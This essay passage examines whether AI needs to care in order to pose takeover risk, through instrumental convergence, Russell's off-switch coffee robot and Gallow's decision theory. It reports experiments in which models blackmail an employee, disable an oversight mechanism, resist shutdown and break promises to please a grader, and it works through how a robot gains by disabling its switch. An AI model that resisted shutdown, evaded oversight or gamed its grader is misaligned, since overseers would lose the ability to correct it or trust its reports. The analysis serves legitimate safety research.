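Attributing welfare to a machine is a bigger step than attributing desires to it, and several philosophers reject that step. *Are current AI systems capable of well-being?* (2025) argues, against Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, that the leading versions of the main theories of welfare do not imply that some current AI systems have it. Veit, in *Is consciousness required for AI welfare?*, maintains that only a sentient being can have welfare. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) is more tentative than Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini and claims only that the technology exists to create "key properties" of systems with wellbeing. Better models won't resolve this disagreement.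 The party planner ran on GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, and already had everything the more permissive theories require, while Boden would not have attributed needs even to a far cleverer planner.

### The case from life

In July 2026 the University of Sussex held a symposium in Boden's memory. At the conference that followed, according to Ball, Anil Seth argued that living systems have "skin in the game" because it is in their nature to keep themselves going. Seth makes the case in full in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, arguing that computation is not enough for consciousness and that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms. He calls this position a form of biological naturalism.

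Seth defends a version of the link between life and mind that Boden had left unproven in 2009. He agrees with her that today's AI is taking the wrong approach, and considers real artificial consciousness unlikely if the technology continues as it has. But he thinks it becomes more plausible as AI becomes more like a brain or a living thing. By that standard, a soft robot that has to work to keep itself intact is a better candidate than a chatbot of any size. Seth's argument is about consciousness, so it supports Boden's premise only if caring requires consciousness.

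Ball reports a caveat from the neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell that neurons and silicon chips differ in countless ways, and somebody has to say which differences matter. In *Defining Biological Naturalism*, a commentary on Seth's article, Kleiner adds that most of the properties Seth explores may not be unique to living systems. If Kleiner is right, the argument from life could become a list of properties for engineers to build into machines.

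The mathematician David Spivak comes closest to Boden's own subject in *Who cares about a computation?* (2026). He recalls that "computers" were once people, often women, who did long calculations by hand. Alan Turing worked out what they did with pencil and paper and turned it into an abstract machine, but left out why they did it. One person may have cared about the mission, another about her family, and another about doing mathematics well. Spivak thinks this care never passed into the machine but stayed with the people who use it.

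Spivak provisionally defines caring about something as seeing a possibility for it and staying faithful to that possibility beyond any particular goal or measurement. Suppose we put a computer in charge of a patient and define success as detecting a heartbeat. Unless another rule forbids it, the computer might install a device that plays the sound of a heartbeat while the patient dies. Someone who cared about the patient would ignore the measurement and run to the bed.

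Spivak agrees with Boden that present computers do not care, but some of his evidence is weak. He reports that language models do poor work unless he keeps watching them. AI agents now often finish long software tasks with little supervision, yet few people would conclude that they have begun to care. Spivak accepts that computers can persist with a goal through setbacks, but he doubts that they would notice when the goal had stopped serving its purpose and want to correct it.

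Unlike Boden, Spivak bets that someone will invent machines that care, which he calls "careputers". He imagines an AI that looks after the servers it runs on. To care about the servers, rather than just monitor them well, the AI would have to be bothered by their decay, and repairing them would have to be the easiest way to stop being bothered. An agent that rewrites its own hunger doesn't meet the second condition, because it has an easier way to stop the hunger than eating. Evolution gave animals signals that are hard to switch off, because animals that could easily ignore hunger or injury did not survive. Spivak believes all of this could in principle run on a computer, but he admits he doesn't know how to specify the part that makes the machine want the servers to be well.

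Companies already have to take a position on whether anything matters to their models. Anthropic says it is unsure whether the interests of its Claude models count morally, and in October 2026 it banned "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model* (2026). In *A warning about 'model welfare'* (2026), Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, agrees with Boden that AIs have no feelings or motivations of their own, but he fears that a model trained to think it may deserve rights could become impossible to control.

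## Does a takeover require caring?

Boden argued that nothing matters to computers and nothing ever will, so they won't want to take over, and therefore they won't. Even if nothing can matter to computers, the last step follows only if something has to want power in order to take it.

It is fair to assume that a takeover requires caring if it is a rebellion, as in films where machines crave power or resent the people who order them about. A machine has to mind an order to resent it. If Boden was right that computers have no needs and so cannot care, they cannot rebel in this sense.

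But a takeover could also begin with a badly specified goal, without the machine caring about anything. People might give a very capable machine a functional goal that isn't quite what they want, and the machine might keep pursuing it after they want it to stop.

People who fear a takeover mostly worry that machines will be given badly specified objectives. In Scientific American's *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell called the Hollywood theory of spontaneously evil machines "just silly". Three years later, Russell (2019) wrote in a newspaper article that machines "have no objectives of their own". That claim fits Boden's argument, but Russell drew the opposite conclusion from it. He reasoned that people therefore have to supply the objectives, and that the more intelligent a machine is, the more likely it is to achieve whatever objective it is given.

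No leading author on AI risk seems to have answered Boden by name. Most of the classic texts predate her essay and respond to others who made similar arguments. The blogger at Conscious Entities did reply to her, and suggested that she had perhaps not engaged enough with the possibility of a takeover. Boden had granted that AI might solve our problems in ways "which don't suit us", and pursuing a badly specified goal would be one such way.

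### Goals that serve other goals

In a ten-minute talk at a conference in Memphis in March 2008, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that even a chess robot could be dangerous. According to the transcript, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), he predicted that a sufficiently powerful one would resist being turned off, copy itself onto other machines and steal resources unless its designers were very careful. It would resist being turned off because it could not play chess while off. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) reported that his nine-year-old nephew had no trouble with this logic, although it had made some adults in his audiences visibly angry.

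Staying switched on would be an instrumental goal for Omohundro's robot, meaning one it pursues only because it helps achieve another goal. Ordinary chess programs already have instrumental goals. A program protects its queen because losing it would make a win less likely, and nobody thinks the program cares about the queen. It doesn't protect its power cable, because it represents only the chessboard. The robot's model of the world includes the cable. To protect the cable, a machine needs this wider model and some way of acting on it, but it doesn't need to care.

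The same is true of MINDER, the simulated nursemaid. If its planning took account of its own off switch, it would have to treat being switched off as another risk to the babies, because they could then fall into the ditch.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument its standard form. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, defended two theses:

- **Orthogonality.** More or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence Bostrom meant skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A brilliant machine might want only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.
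- **Instrumental convergence.** Some instrumental goals are useful for so many final goals that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom listed survival, keeping one's present goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources.

Bostrom wrote that agents with no intrinsic concern for their survival would often still "care instrumentally" about it, which is not caring in Boden's sense. He also disliked Omohundro's term "drives" because it suggests an urge that the machine feels. He pointed out that people fill out their tax returns, but we wouldn't normally say they have a drive to do so.

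Boden could reply that people file their taxes for the sake of something that does matter to them, such as staying out of court, while a machine's chain of reasons ends in a state that doesn't matter to the machine. This may well show that the machine has no real goal. But to predict what it will do, we only need to know which state it steers towards and how good it is at getting there.

Bostrom also rejected an idea very close to Boden's. People pile up wealth largely for comfort and status, so a machine that wants neither might be expected to stop once it had enough to run on. Bostrom's objection was that extra resources are useful for almost anything. Even an agent whose goal is to make just 32 paperclips could keep acquiring resources to check repeatedly that there really are 32. This example depends on a very literal-minded agent with nothing else to do, which keeps pursuing ever smaller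 gains in certainty. If its designers let it stop at 99 per cent certainty, it has no reason to continue.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, another early writer on AI risk, thinks a machine's indifference is itself the danger. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* quotes him as saying that the AI feels neither hatred nor love for people, who are simply "made out of atoms which it can use for something else". Similarly, a builder who drains a pond can kill the newts in it without having anything against them. Boden treated needs as the source of ambition, but they also restrain it. Someone who wants a promotion usually also wants to keep her friends and her self-respect, which rules out many ways of getting promoted. A machine without needs would lack these restraints as well as the ambition.

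### Fetching the coffee

Russell gave the example of a robot whose only task is to fetch coffee. He argued that it would have a strong incentive to disable its own off switch, since it can't fetch the coffee if it is turned off.

Suppose success is worth 1 and failure 0, and there is a 10 per cent chance that somebody switches the robot off before it gets back. The expected value is 0.9 if the robot leaves the switch alone and 1.0 if it disables the switch. So it should disable the switch, even though survival is not part of its goal.

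An obvious remedy is to penalise interference. With a penalty of 0.2, disabling the switch is worth only 0.8, and the robot does better to leave it alone. But this remedy depends on how likely the robot is to be switched off:

| Chance of being switched off | Leave the switch alone | Disable it, no penalty | Disable it, penalty of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 30% | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.8 |

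If the chance of being switched off is 30 per cent, the robot should disable the switch despite the penalty. The penalty in this example works only if it is larger than that chance, and people are most likely to try to switch the robot off when it is behaving badly.

Designers could choose a huge penalty, but they would still have to say what counts as interference. A robot that loses points for touching its switch might lock the kitchen door instead. Omohundro expected the same problem with machines that rewrite their own code. He thought a machine designed with a revulsion against changing itself might build another machine to do the forbidden work.

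Russell preferred to leave the robot unsure of what people want. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote, works out the mathematics of this idea. Its robot tries to maximise value for a human but doesn't know exactly what the human values. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and let the human decide.

Suppose the robot assigns an 80 per cent probability to its owner welcoming coffee, in which case fetching it is worth 1. There is a 20 per cent chance that the owner's doctor has forbidden coffee, in which case fetching it is worth −2. If the robot disables its off switch and fetches the coffee, the expected value is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. If it waits, the owner will stop it in the bad case, which is then worth 0, so the expected value is 0.8. The switch is useful to the robot because the owner has information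 the robot lacks.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that such a robot never loses by waiting if the human chooses rationally, and that it gains if it thinks its plan might turn out either good or bad. The gain disappears when the robot is certain, as in Russell's original case, where it is sure that coffee is what matters and so can only see an attempt to switch it off as a mistake. The gain can also disappear if the human chooses badly. Their example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the toddler switch it off.

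A robot that defers to its owner in this way doesn't have to care about the owner. Whether it resists or defers depends on its goal, what it is unsure of, and how reliable the human's choices are. Machines without needs could therefore be safe, but somebody would have to design them to be safe.

### How general is the problem?

The coffee robot shows that a machine without needs can have a reason to resist people, but not that most machines would have one. The philosopher Gallow used decision theory to find out how far the argument generalises.

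Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and grants that she has desires, which could be anything. If we know nothing about them, we mostly can't predict what she will choose. For any two options with different expected consequences, infinitely many possible desires favour each one. If her desires are drawn at random from all possible desires, and we have no reason to expect her to like one outcome more than another, she is equally likely to choose either option. Gallow found no general bias towards survival, self-improvement or gathering resources.

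Gallow did find that Sia is somewhat more likely to choose options that leave less to chance, preserve her desires, or give her more choices later, but concluded that these three biases support the prediction of catastrophe "at best weakly". Other philosophers doubt even part of this. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin points out that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it is to "promote" a goal.

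Gallow's best point is that something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. A billion dollars would help most people with most of their plans, yet few try to become billionaires, because it takes too much time and probably won't work. If Sia's only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, building an empire first would only delay the delivery.

The coffee calculation leaves this out because it assumes that disabling the switch has no drawbacks and always works. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that the owner notices the tampering and unplugs the robot. The robot then succeeds only 80 per cent of the time if it tampers, and it should leave the switch alone even without a penalty. But a more skilful robot would be less likely to be noticed, so this protection weakens as machines improve.

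Random desires are also a poor guide to the machines that companies build. Gallow concedes that a system trained for a task is more likely to want to do that task than to want something random. Most tasks go better if the machine stays on until it has finished, so resistance is more likely than Gallow's even odds suggest. On the other hand, many tasks are modest, such as fetching milk.

Even so, this is the best defence of Boden's conclusion that doesn't rely on her premise. Gallow assumes that Sia has desires and still finds no good general argument that she would be catastrophic. But this supports only a tentative "probably not" based on general reasoning, whereas Boden was certain. Gallow recommends speculating less and doing more careful empirical work.

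### Evidence from recent models

In a 2025 Anthropic experiment, a model played an assistant at a fictional company. It learned from an email that an employee was having an affair and blackmailed the employee. Many people took results like this as a sign that AI systems had begun to scheme.

Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute were not convinced. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), they compared research on scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee called Washoe famously signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan. But when the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded and counted every sign made by another chimpanzee, Nim, he found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting Nim. Nim's celebrated sixteen-sign "sentence" was a repetitive demand for an orange.

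Summerfield and colleagues saw similar weaknesses in the AI studies, such as a reliance on anecdotes and a lack of control conditions. They noted that the blackmail scenario closed off other ways of reaching the goal and put the model under strong pressure. In other tests, researchers told a model to answer as many questions as possible and also to shut itself down, then described its wavering as resistance to shutdown. Nobody would call a model a threat to humanity if it wavered in the same way between recommending two desserts. Summerfield and colleagues also compared models to actors, since a man who plays a gangster on stage may be gentle at home.

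These are good reasons not to conclude that a model is malicious or afraid of death, and Boden would surely have agreed with them. They are less reassuring about badly specified goals. In one study that Summerfield and colleagues discuss, researchers told a model to achieve its goal "at all costs", and it sometimes disabled an oversight mechanism to do so. Perhaps it was only following instructions, but that is exactly what Russell was worried about. An AI agent that is only playing a ruthless assistant could also do real harm if it has a working email account. Summerfield and colleagues called for more rigorous experiments because they took the danger seriously.

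A year later, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reported an experiment with much better controls. The researchers work at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception. When companies train a model by reinforcement learning, an automated grader often scores its work. A model that does what its developers intend and a model that does whatever scores well behave identically as long as the grader rewards the right things. To tell them apart, Højmark and colleagues changed what models believed about the grader.

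Researchers took an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that included no safety training, and made two copies of each. They trained one copy of each on thousands of invented memos, articles and papers describing a grader that rewards finishing the task by any means and company leaders who insist on honesty. For the other copy, they swapped the two preferences. The documents never described how an AI behaves, so they gave the models no behaviour to imitate.

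Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and it could complete its coding task only by breaking the promise. The table shows how often it did so in about 300 attempts:

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version kept its word when it believed that honesty scored well, and usually broke it otherwise. In a second test, which tempted the models to falsify regulatory reports, beliefs about the grader again affected the late version much more. Højmark and colleagues also tested trivial preferences, such as single or double quotation marks in code. As training went on, the models increasingly chose the grader's preferences over those of users and company leaders. Their choices changed comparatively little in conflicts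 that did not involve the grader, so training had not simply made them more obedient to everyone.

Højmark and colleagues defined reward-seeking by how much a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about the grader, so their result holds whether or not a high score matters to the model in Boden's sense. The result comes from a single training run and mostly short tasks, and they had to revise their documents many times before the method worked reliably. Breaking a promise in a coding test is also far less serious than a takeover. But the experiment shows how training can give a model a functional goal that its developers never intended.

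The problem extends beyond o3. Højmark and colleagues cite the testing group METR, which detected more cheating in the newer GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. OpenAI also disclosed several incidents in 2026 in which its agents misbehaved.

In 2024 Inman Harvey, an artificial-life researcher at Sussex, argued that AI tools have no motivations of their own, so the risk lies with the people who use them. Unlike Gallow's argument, this one relies on a premise very like Boden's. A dictator could indeed use an indifferent machine as easily as a nurse could. But people can be to blame for what a machine does without being able to control it. The owner of the coffee robot, for example, may be entirely to blame for giving it a careless order and still be unable to switch it off.
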